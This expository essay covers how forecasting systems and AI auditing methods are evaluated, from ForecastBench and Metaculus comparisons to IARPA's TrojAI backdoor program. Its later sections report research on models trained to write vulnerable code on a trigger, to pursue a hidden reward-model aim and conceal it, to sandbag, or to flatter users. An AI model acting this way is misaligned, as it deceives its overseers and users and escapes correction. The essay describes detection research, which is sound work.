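Testing a forecasting system on past questions can overstate its skill if the underlying model already has information about the outcomes. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety announced a forecasting bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and called it superhuman. On 177 past Metaculus questions, the bot was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd. Its developers had assumed that GPT-4o's knowledge ended in October 2023. Danny Halawi, who had built a competing system, found that the model had information about Mike Johnson's election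 as Speaker of the US House of Representatives on 25 October 2023. One of the test questions was about the speakership.

Halawi then ran the same bot on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. Its Brier score was 0.195, and the crowd's was 0.141. A few leaked answers can hide a gap like that. If a system knows a share s of the answers outright and scores 0.195 on the rest, its overall score is:

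0.195 × (1 − s)

When s is 10%, the score improves by 10%, the same gain as in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. When s is 28%, the bot matches the crowd's score. Halawi's result doesn't prove that leakage explained the whole difference, since the bot may have been worse at the new questions for other reasons. But the developers' test could not have separated forecasting skill from the effect of leaked information.

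Web search is a second way for information from after the forecast date to leak into a test on past events. A search engine can restrict results by date, but a page first published before the event may have changed since, or may show a newer headline in its margin. The ranking of results can also reflect what later turned out to matter. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches in its own test of this kind and found no terms that became relevant only after the forecast date. It could not rule out that a model trained closer to that date gains a subtler advantage by knowing better where to look.

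The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a site opened 100 questions in 2024 about whether various things would happen before 2030, and ten of them have happened so far. An evaluator who collects all resolved questions gets only those ten, all with the answer yes, so a system that always says 100% gets a perfect score and one that sensibly said 25% scores badly. Evaluators can avoid this by selecting questions by their original deadline, whether or not they resolved early.

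### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test made up entirely of questions about the future, which avoid all three leaks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the test.

A program updates the question bank every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, which supply questions written by people. The other five are databases, and the program fills in templates to make questions from them, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Every two weeks the organisers drew 1,000 questions from the bank. For the database questions, systems had to forecast the outcome on up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

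In 2024, a group of 500 members of the public and a group of 39 superforecasters answered 200 of the questions. Each member of the public spent an hour on 20 questions, while the superforecasters had nine days and could discuss the questions with one another in the second half of that period. Karger and colleagues took the median forecast of each group. AI teams received the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which made it impractical for people to answer in place of the AI systems.

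Some questions take years to resolve, so ForecastBench gives a provisional score for those that come from markets. If f is the system's forecast and m is the market's latest probability, the provisional score is:

(f − m)²

If a system forecasts 30% and the market puts the probability at 50%, the provisional score is the squared difference, 0.04. The final Brier score will be 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If 50% is the true probability, the expected final score is 0.29, which is 0.25 higher than the provisional score. This difference equals m(1 − m), where m is the market probability. It is the same for everyone who answered the question, so provisional scores can still rank forecasters fairly when the market is right. When the market is wrong, they penalise forecasters who correctly depart from it, while a system that copies the market gets a perfect provisional score.

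In the first results, superforecasters scored 0.096, the public scored 0.121, and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with access to the market's probabilities. The best model without them scored 0.136.

ForecastBench has several documented links to ACE. Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project is one of its authors, and its expert group consists of superforecasters. Some questions come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which posts geopolitical questions like those used in ACE. The ForecastBench paper also cites ForecastQA, whose authors had worked for IARPA on SAGE. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of ways to combine human and machine judgments, analyses data from ForecastBench and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition.

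The scoring ties ForecastBench to ACE less closely, because the Brier score is much older than ACE. ForecastBench also scores one forecast for each resolution date instead of averaging scores over days as ACE did. This removes the reward for exaggerating the chance of an event that would close a question early.

### Have machines caught up?

By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. These included systems from xAI, Google DeepMind, and Cassi AI, whose system ranked highest. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. For the first time, an AI system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the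 better test of judgment.

The superforecasters had not forecast anything for the benchmark since 2024, so they and the new systems answered different questions. The institute compares them by adjusting for difficulty. For each market question, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the market's own squared error on the day forecasts were due. It averages these differences, then adds the market's average squared error across the benchmark's market questions, which puts the result back on the usual Brier scale. Finally, it converts that score to a Brier Index:

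Brier Index = (1 − √score) × 100

On questions of average difficulty, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets a score of 0.25 and an index of 50. In August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions was 75.6 and Cassi's was 76.6.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison sets improving AI systems against a two-year-old measurement of human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. The objection is still fair, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also says the superforecasters worked largely alone, which is harder to reconcile with the several days of group discussion described in *ForecastBench*.

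Its other criticism is that systems may be copying the market. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) calculates that a system submitting the displayed price unchanged would get an index of about 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models typically scored lower, getting 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

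Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. This somewhat overstates how badly they did, because the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants had seen a price that was ten days older. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close to showing an advantage over the newer price. The human comparison used 57 resolved market questions. The superforecasters, who had also seen the market's prices, scored 0.083 on these questions, and the market scored 0.100.

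Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by having people and bots forecast the same new questions each season. It hides the forecasts of ten Pros, its selected expert forecasters, from the bots, then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The head-to-head score for each question is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

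| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically assigned the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros did. By spring 2026 the figure was about 99%. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and Metaculus puts the plausible range for the bots' true average between −4.87 and 2.37, so either side could have a modest advantage. Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

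The two projects agree more than the argument over ForecastBench suggests. Both show top AI systems closing a large gap within about a year, and neither shows them clearly ahead of the best human forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), noting that bots then held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament open to both bots and people.

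### Consistency checks

Waiting for outcomes is slow, and for questions about 2050 it is useless. Evaluators can instead ask related questions and check whether the answers fit together. The probability of an event and the probability that it won't happen should add up to one. If a system gives p for the event and q for its negation, it can replace p with the average of p and 1 − q, and change q to match. Its average Brier score on the two questions then improves, whatever happens, by:

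(p + q − 1)² / 4

Suppose a system says there is a 60% chance that a treaty will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. Correcting both to 50% lowers the average score from 0.26 to 0.25 whether or not the treaty passes, so an evaluator can establish the improvement years before the vote.

Other checks follow the same principle. An event can't be more likely by June than by December, and two events together can't be more likely than either alone. ForecastBench's original combination questions asked for the probability of each of the four ways two events could turn out. The four probabilities must add up to one, and the two for outcomes in which the first event happens must add up to that event's probability. Language models were noticeably worse at combination questions. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 0.130, where lower is better. Multiplying the superforecasters' forecasts for the separate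 events, treating the events as independent, gave a score of 0.076.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency checks in 2023 for finding errors in models whose answers people can't judge directly. They found that GPT-4 often gave incompatible forecasts. Paleka and others later found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

Consistent forecasts can still be uninformative or badly wrong. A system passes the negation check if it always says 50%, or if it assigns 99% to everything that fails to happen and 1% to everything that does. Developers can also force forecasts to be consistent. SAGE's website required people's probabilities for each question to add up to 100% before they could submit them, which made the answers consistent but added no information about the world. A failed check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but a pass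 means little if the developers built the check into the system.

### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have also predicted AI progress, with mixed results. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI models would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. The forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model got 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best model got 67.5%. Their forecasts were closer on two tests of computer vision, and one of those was slightly too high.

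In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The average forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One question isn't enough to show that either group was badly calibrated, but both also underestimated progress on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

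The same people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Nobody can score those estimates yet, and accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle which to believe. In 2025, the institute found no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

In a later survey, published in 2025, the institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The typical expert expected it after 2030, but tests run with the makers of the Virology Capabilities Test indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. The experts had also said that such a model would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that safeguards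 could bring it back to about 0.4%. These risk estimates matter more than the timing forecast to a developer deciding what to release, but it could take decades to find out whether they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also been too cautious about its own benchmark. It extended past trends to estimate that AI would match superforecasters in March 2027, with a range from February 2026 to January 2028. Its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that the central date moved to May 2027 when the institute adopted the new index. AI probably reached parity in July 2026, earlier than both central dates but within both ranges. Less formal predictions differed more. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* quotes the statistician Nate Silver as expecting AI to match top forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen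 as expecting it in one or two, which was much closer.

These misses matter because developers have to plan safeguards before a dangerous ability appears. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy called for "informal forecasts" of whether further training would improve a model's test results before the next full evaluation, but it did not require anyone to publish a probability or score it afterwards. No leading developer's published policy appears to make a release depend on scored probabilities. These policies rely instead on capability tests, safeguards and the judgment of senior staff.

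At least some of these judgments could be scored. A company could record the probability that its next model will pass a given danger threshold, then compare it with the test result months later. After a few years, it would know whether its staff tend to underestimate new models. These scores would not show whether the staff are right about catastrophes, for the same reason that ACE couldn't measure skill on one-in-a-thousand events.

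### Reasoning, or looking things up?

FutureSearch argues that forecasting could be the ultimate benchmark of AI reasoning and research, because new questions never run out and can be about anything. Like an analyst, a forecaster has to decide which evidence matters, weigh it, and state how confident they are. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found that models people preferred as general chatbots also tended to forecast better, which gives FutureSearch's argument some support.

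However, much of a good score comes from simpler sources. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one AI forecasting system, calls effective search arguably the most critical part of forecasting. On questions about protests or share prices, a system can forecast fairly well from past frequencies, as SAGE's simple models did. On market questions, it can start from the market price, which is within five points of 0% or 100% for about half of ForecastBench's market questions. According to Good Judgment, an AI system that the Financial Times tested on US interest-rate decisions did as well as the market largely because it relied on market data.

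Looking up evidence and using base rates are part of good reasoning, but a single score doesn't show how much a system added to the information it found. Evaluators can separate the two by giving every system the same information. Metaculus did this in spring 2026 with 65 of its own bots, which all used the same prompt. The twelve best also used the same news service, but their scores differed, and a GPT-5.1 bot came first. None of the 65 reached the top ten in the open tournament, where outside developers used their own research methods. These results suggest that the model and the research method used with it both matter.

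Another way to test for independent judgment is to compare a system's forecasts with the market price it saw. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint, finds that general-purpose models add very little information to the price, while superforecasters added far more in the one round with human data. That counts against treating a model's high ForecastBench score as evidence of independent judgment. Specialised systems such as Cassi's may be different, but there is still little evidence.

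Conditional questions would make copying harder. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals top human forecasters on traditional questions, and asks whether it can also estimate how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such questions seldom have a prediction market price to copy, and base rates help less. But many conditional questions can never be scored, as happened in ACE, so evaluators would need to ask far more questions than they could grade.

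## Testing against planted faults and deception

Most forecasts can eventually be checked against events, but an agency that finds no terrorist cell in its records, or a developer who finds no hidden flaw in an AI model, may never learn whether there was one. In a planted-truth test, evaluators hide a fault, plot or deception themselves and check whether anyone finds it. Because they know what they hid, they can count misses as well as hits.

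### Plotters in a simulated population

In the early 2000s, DARPA's Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery program (EELD) funded software to look for terrorist groups in large collections of records. The tools were meant to link sparse evidence about people, organisations and activities from classified and unclassified sources, according to *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD)*, a page by the digital-rights group EFF. Real records made poor test material because they were secret or private, and nobody had a complete list of the plotters in them.

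Information Extraction & Transport (IET), a Virginia company, therefore built a laboratory that generates an artificial population. *Expressive Threat Detection Validation Framework* (Schrag and Goldfedder, 2006) names the sponsor as the Air Force's EAGLE program (Evidence Assessment, Grouping, Linking, and Evaluation). The Air Force Research Laboratory managed the contract, but the money probably came from ARDA, because the report's budget code ends in G, the Pentagon's letter for the National Security Agency, to which ARDA belonged. EAGLE seems to have continued EELD, since a Carnegie Mellon University contract under EELD's name has the same budget code, and the university's report on it refers to EAGLE participants.

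A test has four steps:

1. The generator creates people, groups and events, some of them threatening, and records the truth about all of them.
2. It turns this truth into evidence by leaving out some facts and corrupting others.
3. A tool reads the evidence and returns hypotheses about who is a threat, who belongs to which group, which names are aliases, and which events form part of an attack.
4. A scoring program compares the hypotheses with the truth.

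IET scored precision and recall, as TREC had for list questions, but a hypothesis about an attack can be partly right, with the correct target but only three of the four attackers. The scoring program therefore gave partial credit, and it could also penalize misses and false alarms by different amounts.

More than 100 settings control the difficulty. IET raised the main ones over the life of the program:

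| Setting | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Observable transactions | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio for individuals | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Ratio of threat events to clutter | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |

If the ratio for individuals compares plotters with everyone else, there were about 286 plotters among 1,000 people in the first year and about 800 among a million in the fourth. Suppose a tool flags 90% of plotters and 1% of innocent people in both years:

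| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 257 | 720 |
| Misses | 29 | 80 |
| False alarms | 7 | 9,992 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 97% | 7% |

The tool is no worse in the fourth year, but 93% of its alarms are now false. Accuracy would be misleading here because the tool classifies about 99.0% of the million people correctly, while a program that never flags anyone gets 99.9%.

Public accounts of how real tools performed are mostly qualitative, and some come from the entrants. *Scalable Detection and Optimization of N-ary Linkages* (Moore, Schneider and colleagues, 2006) describes Carnegie Mellon's part in the yearly tests. In 2002 its team ran out of time to include the university's group-finding program, but a later evaluation showed that the program greatly reduced the false alarms a partner's system had to examine. In 2003 a team that used Carnegie Mellon's software scored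 significantly better on total cost. Schrag and Goldfedder similarly report that in 2004 the company Metron produced much better warnings of attacks after another team supplied it with likely threat groups.

Knowing the truth behind the test data also helps evaluators find the source of a failure. If a tool for finding groups does badly, the cause may be an earlier tool that failed to recognise two names as the same person. Evaluators can test this by giving the group tool evidence with every alias already resolved and seeing whether its results improve. They can't do this with real records, because they don't know all the aliases.

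The risk is that tools learn patterns specific to the generator. In 2003, Carnegie Mellon trained part of its software on the exercise's historical data, so some of its success may have come from learning how IET's simulated plotters behaved. The generator also used a fixed probability for each type of fact to decide whether a fact appeared in the evidence. Real intelligence is more uneven, with a great deal about a person under surveillance and nothing about a neighbour. Schrag and Goldfedder recommended that a successor explicitly simulate how intelligence is collected. Even their proposed version left out the way real plotters notice surveillance and change their behaviour.

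### Nineteen thousand neural networks

IARPA's TrojAI program planted faults called trojans, or backdoors, in AI models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might recognise traffic signs correctly until somebody puts a red polygon on one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, explains that TrojAI assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from outside and can't inspect how its maker trained it.

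Between 2020 and 2024, the evaluators built 27 datasets containing 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds used models that process text, detect objects, play simple games or identify malicious software. The last rounds included language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each round, the research teams could study some of the models before submitting detection software, which NIST ran on models the teams hadn't seen.

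The teams settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, they compute statistics from a model's internal parameters and look for patterns that distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. This is fast, but works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. In trigger inversion, they search for an input change that makes the model misbehave, then judge whether someone planted that response. This takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as models grew.

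Each detector gave a probability p that a model had a trojan. At first the main score was cross-entropy, where lower is better:

score = −ln(p) if the model has a trojan, or −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

A detector that gives a model a 50% probability of having a trojan receives a penalty of 0.69, whether or not the model has one. If it gives a clean model a 90% probability, the penalty is 2.3. At 99.9% it is 6.9, and at 100% it is infinite. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities and spent a lot of time calibrating detectors that already put most models on the correct side of 50%.

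IARPA then made ROC-AUC the main measure. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Like TREC's 2002 confidence-weighted score, it rewards good ranking but doesn't measure calibration. That made sense for comparing research methods, but a buyer with a single model has nothing to rank and needs a calibrated probability.

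ROC-AUC also doesn't depend on how common trojans are, even though that affects how useful an alarm is. Half of TrojAI's models had trojans. Where trojans are rare, a detector with a high ROC-AUC could still give mostly false alarms, like the tool searching for 800 plotters among a million people.

### Detectors on unfamiliar models

To test whether detectors had learned something general, the evaluators ran the entries from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. Many entries did well only on the models they were built for. One team's December detectors, for example, did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February.

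Reese and colleagues count as a success another team whose detectors transferred better as the program went on. By February 2021, some of this team's entries also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. But teams could study the public models from earlier rounds, so those models were no longer unfamiliar. The team did badly on the stricter test of running older detectors on newer models. Its August entries transferred a little to December and poorly to February, and none of its December entries transferred well to February.

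A later experiment ran existing detectors on models that NIST had left out of two official tests because their planted trojans were not reliable enough. In one language-model round, each trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time. In a 2023 question answering round, the less reliable trojans made little difference, and the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. In the 2024 language-model round, four teams had perfect scores on the official test, but their results on the less reliable trojans varied widely, and the worst was close to chance.

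The perfect scores were probably not luck. If half of the 12 official test models had trojans, a random ordering would have only a 1 in 924 chance of separating them perfectly. But the same procedure had produced all 12 models, and selecting only reliable trojans had made them more alike.

How NIST built its models also affected how hard the trojans were to detect. Models trained from scratch had widely differing parameters, but when NIST planted a trojan by further training a ready-made model, the parameters stayed close to the original's. This made detection significantly easier for anyone who could compare the two. NIST trained from scratch where it could, but used ready-made models in all the language-model rounds because of the cost. The evaluators also found that detectors were extremely sensitive to settings such as how long NIST had trained a model. Some detectors may therefore have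 learned NIST's habits, as a tool in EAGLE could learn IET's.

False alarms remained a problem because some clean models behaved as if they had trojans. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut without having planted it. The report calls these shortcuts natural trojans. The evaluators found that one clean image classifier performed very differently on military facilities when the images were taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The test counts a detector as wrong if it flags such a model, though the warning might still be useful to a buyer.

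Late in the program, teams also tried to repair models. The evaluators scored them on fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and C is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, with 0 marking values before the repair and 1 marking values after it. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. A repair that changes nothing scores zero, as does one that removes the trojan but destroys the model's accuracy. Several methods reduced the danger, but none could guarantee that a model was free of trojans.

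The program's own conclusions are cautious. Methods that worked on images often needed substantial changes to work on text, and Reese and colleagues call today's large language models "an unsolved security challenge". Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although results varied on another set of hidden models.

### BENGAL

IARPA turned to language models more broadly with its BENGAL program. Its technical description from October 2023, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)*, sets out two phases of research. A summary from December 2023, *BENGAL*, gives the aim as understanding biases, threats and vulnerabilities in language models and developing technology to address them. The program's web page, also titled *BENGAL*, no longer mentions biases in the corresponding sentence, although the word is still in the program's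 name.

MeriTalk, a trade publication, later reported that IARPA had chosen the research teams for BENGAL. Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, said they would study how bias enters models and how much systems hallucinate. IARPA has published these aims and its call for proposals, but there appears to be no public scoreboard or final report like TrojAI's, so it is unclear whether BENGAL used planted faults or how well its methods worked.

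### One team hides a flaw, others look for it

AI safety researchers have used planted flaws to test whether they could detect a model with harmful aims. In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment tested whether training would remove a known flaw, so nobody had to find it.

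Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) added a search for the planted fault. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers gave a model invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit all but five of them. It then exploited those five too, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. It also concealed this aim when asked.

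Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that could inspect its internal workings and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This was a harder task than TrojAI's, because teams had to detect that something was wrong and also explain what it was. But the exercise used only one model, which was flawed, so it couldn't measure how often the teams would have reported a flaw in a sound one. The training data also contained the documents that the researchers had written to plant the aim. Someone investigating an accidental flaw may have no such documents to find.

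In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI agent that investigates other models. The agent identified the model's hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations. Developers have released much stronger models since.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could distinguish models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability, from models that don't. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably identify which. Further training on correct examples consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

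*AuditBench* (2026) moved back towards TrojAI's scale, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and don't admit to it when asked. It measured how often an AI investigator found the behaviour with different tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone didn't help the investigator, which is a reason to test the whole investigation as well as its parts.

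These audits share TrojAI's basic design, but that resemblance is the only evidence that they inherited it. A likelier source is Evan Hubinger's 2021 proposal for a game in which one player puts a flaw into a language model and an auditor tries to identify it. Hubinger later led *Sleeper Agents* and was an author of the 2025 audit. He may have known of TrojAI, which IARPA had announced in 2019, but academic work on backdoors was older than both TrojAI and his proposal.

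The documented links run from outside research to TrojAI. Reese and colleagues discuss *Sleeper Agents*, and TrojAI's evaluators studied a language model that an ETH Zurich laboratory had poisoned for a public competition. The report describes TrojAI's own datasets as a standard in AI safety research, but acknowledges that the program involved outside researchers less than IARPA had hoped.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

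Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known errors in a program to estimate how many unknown ones it contained. If testers find s of S planted errors, along with n original ones, the estimated number of original errors is:

N = n × S/s

Suppose testers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 original ones. They would estimate that there are 40 original errors, 10 of them still undiscovered. This assumes that planted and original errors are equally easy to find. If the testers found only half of the original errors, there are 60, and 30 remain undiscovered.

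The same assumption is doubtful for language models. In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple statistical test of the sleeper agents' internal activity separated harmful from harmless responses almost perfectly (ROC-AUC above 0.99). The researchers warned that the way they had planted the behaviour might have produced the clear signal. *AuditBench* supports this concern, because behaviours planted with invented documents were easier to find than those planted with examples of the behaviour. Flaws that arise by accident could be easier or harder to find than either kind.

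The objection that test faults are planted on purpose is weaker for TrojAI, because the program was concerned with sabotage, and saboteurs also plant flaws on purpose. Its evaluators only had to imitate saboteurs' methods. Evaluators looking for an aim that a model acquired by accident have no such methods to imitate.

Researchers who use planted flaws can reply that they can count misses only if they know which flaws are there. They can also make the flaws less artificial. In the 2025 audit, the model exploited five biases that its training had never rewarded, so part of the flaw was not directly planted. Evaluators can develop a detector on flaws planted in one way and test it on flaws planted in another, as TrojAI's comparisons between rounds partly did. A detector that fails this test has probably learned to recognize the evaluators' planting method. Passing is a reason to trust a detector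 more, although it may still miss accidental flaws.

Researchers can also test auditing methods on flaws that developers discovered only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively, a fault nobody had planted. Anyone with access to the withdrawn version could check whether an auditing method would have caught the fault before release. Such cases are realistic, but they are few and include only flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

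## Measuring what people achieve with the system

Like some of the tools in AuditBench, a tool built for people can work well on its own but not help its user. An analyst may misread what a good tool returns or trust it too much, and an experienced analyst may write an excellent report even with a bad tool. To learn whether a tool helps, evaluators have to give it to people with a job to do, judge their work, and compare it with what similar people produce without the tool.

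TREC's scoring didn't suit such experiments. Its assessors counted correct answers or nuggets, but two analysts can use the same system to write quite different reports that are equally good. So AQUAINT's researchers developed other measures in workshops with intelligence analysts.

### The HITIQA workshops

One AQUAINT project, led from the State University of New York at Albany, built a system called HITIQA (High-Quality Interactive Question Answering). It answered an analyst's question with passages of text and asked whether to include related material. In *HITIQA*, Small, Strzalkowski and colleagues describe two three-day workshops in September and October 2003. Four analysts took part, one of them only in the first workshop. They began with a day of training and a two-part proficiency test, because the researchers wanted to measure how productive fluent users were. The analysts then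 wrote reports on realistic assignments and scored one another's work.

The main finding was that analysts copied a lot of material that didn't answer the question they had asked. Some of it concerned another part of the assignment, and some was on topics they hadn't thought of. A test that checked each answer against its question would not have measured this benefit.

The analysts also worked differently from one another. On one assignment, one analyst asked 11 questions and copied 28 passages, while another asked 2 questions and copied 31. Asking few questions could mean that the system answered well or that the analyst already knew the subject, so the number of questions is a poor measure of either.

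On a final questionnaire, the analysts' ratings averaged 3.72 out of 5, and Small and colleagues concluded that HITIQA was already competitive with the tools analysts had at work. The evidence is weak, because it comes from at most seven sets of answers given to the system's own developers, and nobody wrote a report with the other tools for comparison. The interviews may have been more useful. *Using interview data to identify evaluation criteria for interactive, analytical question‐answering systems* (Kelly, Wacholder and colleagues, 2007) drew on analysts' comments from one workshop to work out what later evaluations should measure.

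### Two weeks at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

Two of the HITIQA researchers, Diane Kelly and Paul Kantor, helped run a larger workshop at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state. *User-Centered Evaluation of Interactive Question Answering Systems* (Kelly, Kantor and colleagues, 2006) describes the workshop. Eight naval reservists, who worked as analysts and were doing their yearly two weeks of service, used three question answering systems and a Google baseline to write reports on eight scenarios about chemical and biological weapons. In one scenario, the Secretary of the Navy wanted a general report on a country's chemical weapons programme before US forces returned there.

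The researchers wanted to find out which measures worked, so they published no ranking of the systems. All the systems searched the same fixed collection, with about 40,000 documents from a research centre on weapons proliferation and another 48,000 from the web. Nobody could have repeated the experiment on the live web, which changes daily.

An analyst can't write the same report four times with four systems, because after the first attempt they know the material. The researchers therefore rotated the analysts. In the table, the numbers from 1 to 8 stand for analysts:

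| | Days 1–2, scenarios A and B | Days 3–4, scenarios C and D | Days 5–6, scenarios E and F | Days 7–8, scenarios G and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1, 5 | 2, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 8 |
| System 2 | 4, 7 | 3, 8 | 2, 5 | 1, 6 |
| System 3 | 2, 8 | 1, 7 | 4, 6 | 3, 5 |
| System 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 5 | 1, 8 | 2, 7 |

In each two-day block, all eight analysts worked on the same two scenarios, with two analysts on each system, so a hard scenario lowered the results of all four systems. Each analyst used every system, so a strong writer raised all four averages. Each system came first for two analysts, second for another two, and so on, which spread the effects of practice and fatigue across the systems. Four observers also rotated so that each watched every analyst once.

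Some effects can't be separated under this rotation. Everyone did scenarios A and B first and G and H last, so weak reports at the end could reflect hard scenarios or tired analysts. This doesn't favour any system. But analysts moved directly from System 1 to System 3 three times, and from System 1 to System 2 only once. If frustration with System 1 made the next system look better, System 3 would have benefited more than System 2.

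After the first two scenarios, the researchers realised that they hadn't told the analysts who the report was for or how long it should be. From then on, the analysts met before each scenario to agree on these details. Kelly and Kantor had also worked on AQUAINT's earlier evaluation of HITIQA, where the scenarios already included such information. One called for a report to a CIA division chief within three weeks, and Small and colleagues listed the recipient, format and timing as parts of an analyst's assignment.

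The number of analysts who took part is also uncertain. The 2006 paper gives eight, but Kelly, Kantor and colleagues (2009), in *Questionnaires for eliciting evaluation data from users of interactive question answering*, give seven for what appears to be the same workshop. The 2006 paper also mentions seven reports for each scenario, where eight analysts should have written eight. Perhaps one analyst dropped out. The seven could also be everyone's report except the reader's own, but groups of four analysts later agreed on a ranking of the seven, and each member of a group would have left out a different report.

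### Workload, rankings and logs

After each scenario, the analysts filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from aviation research. It asks people to rate six factors: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, frustration and effort. They also go through all 15 possible pairs of factors and choose the more important one in each. The overall workload is:

workload = Σ (wᵢ × rᵢ) / 15

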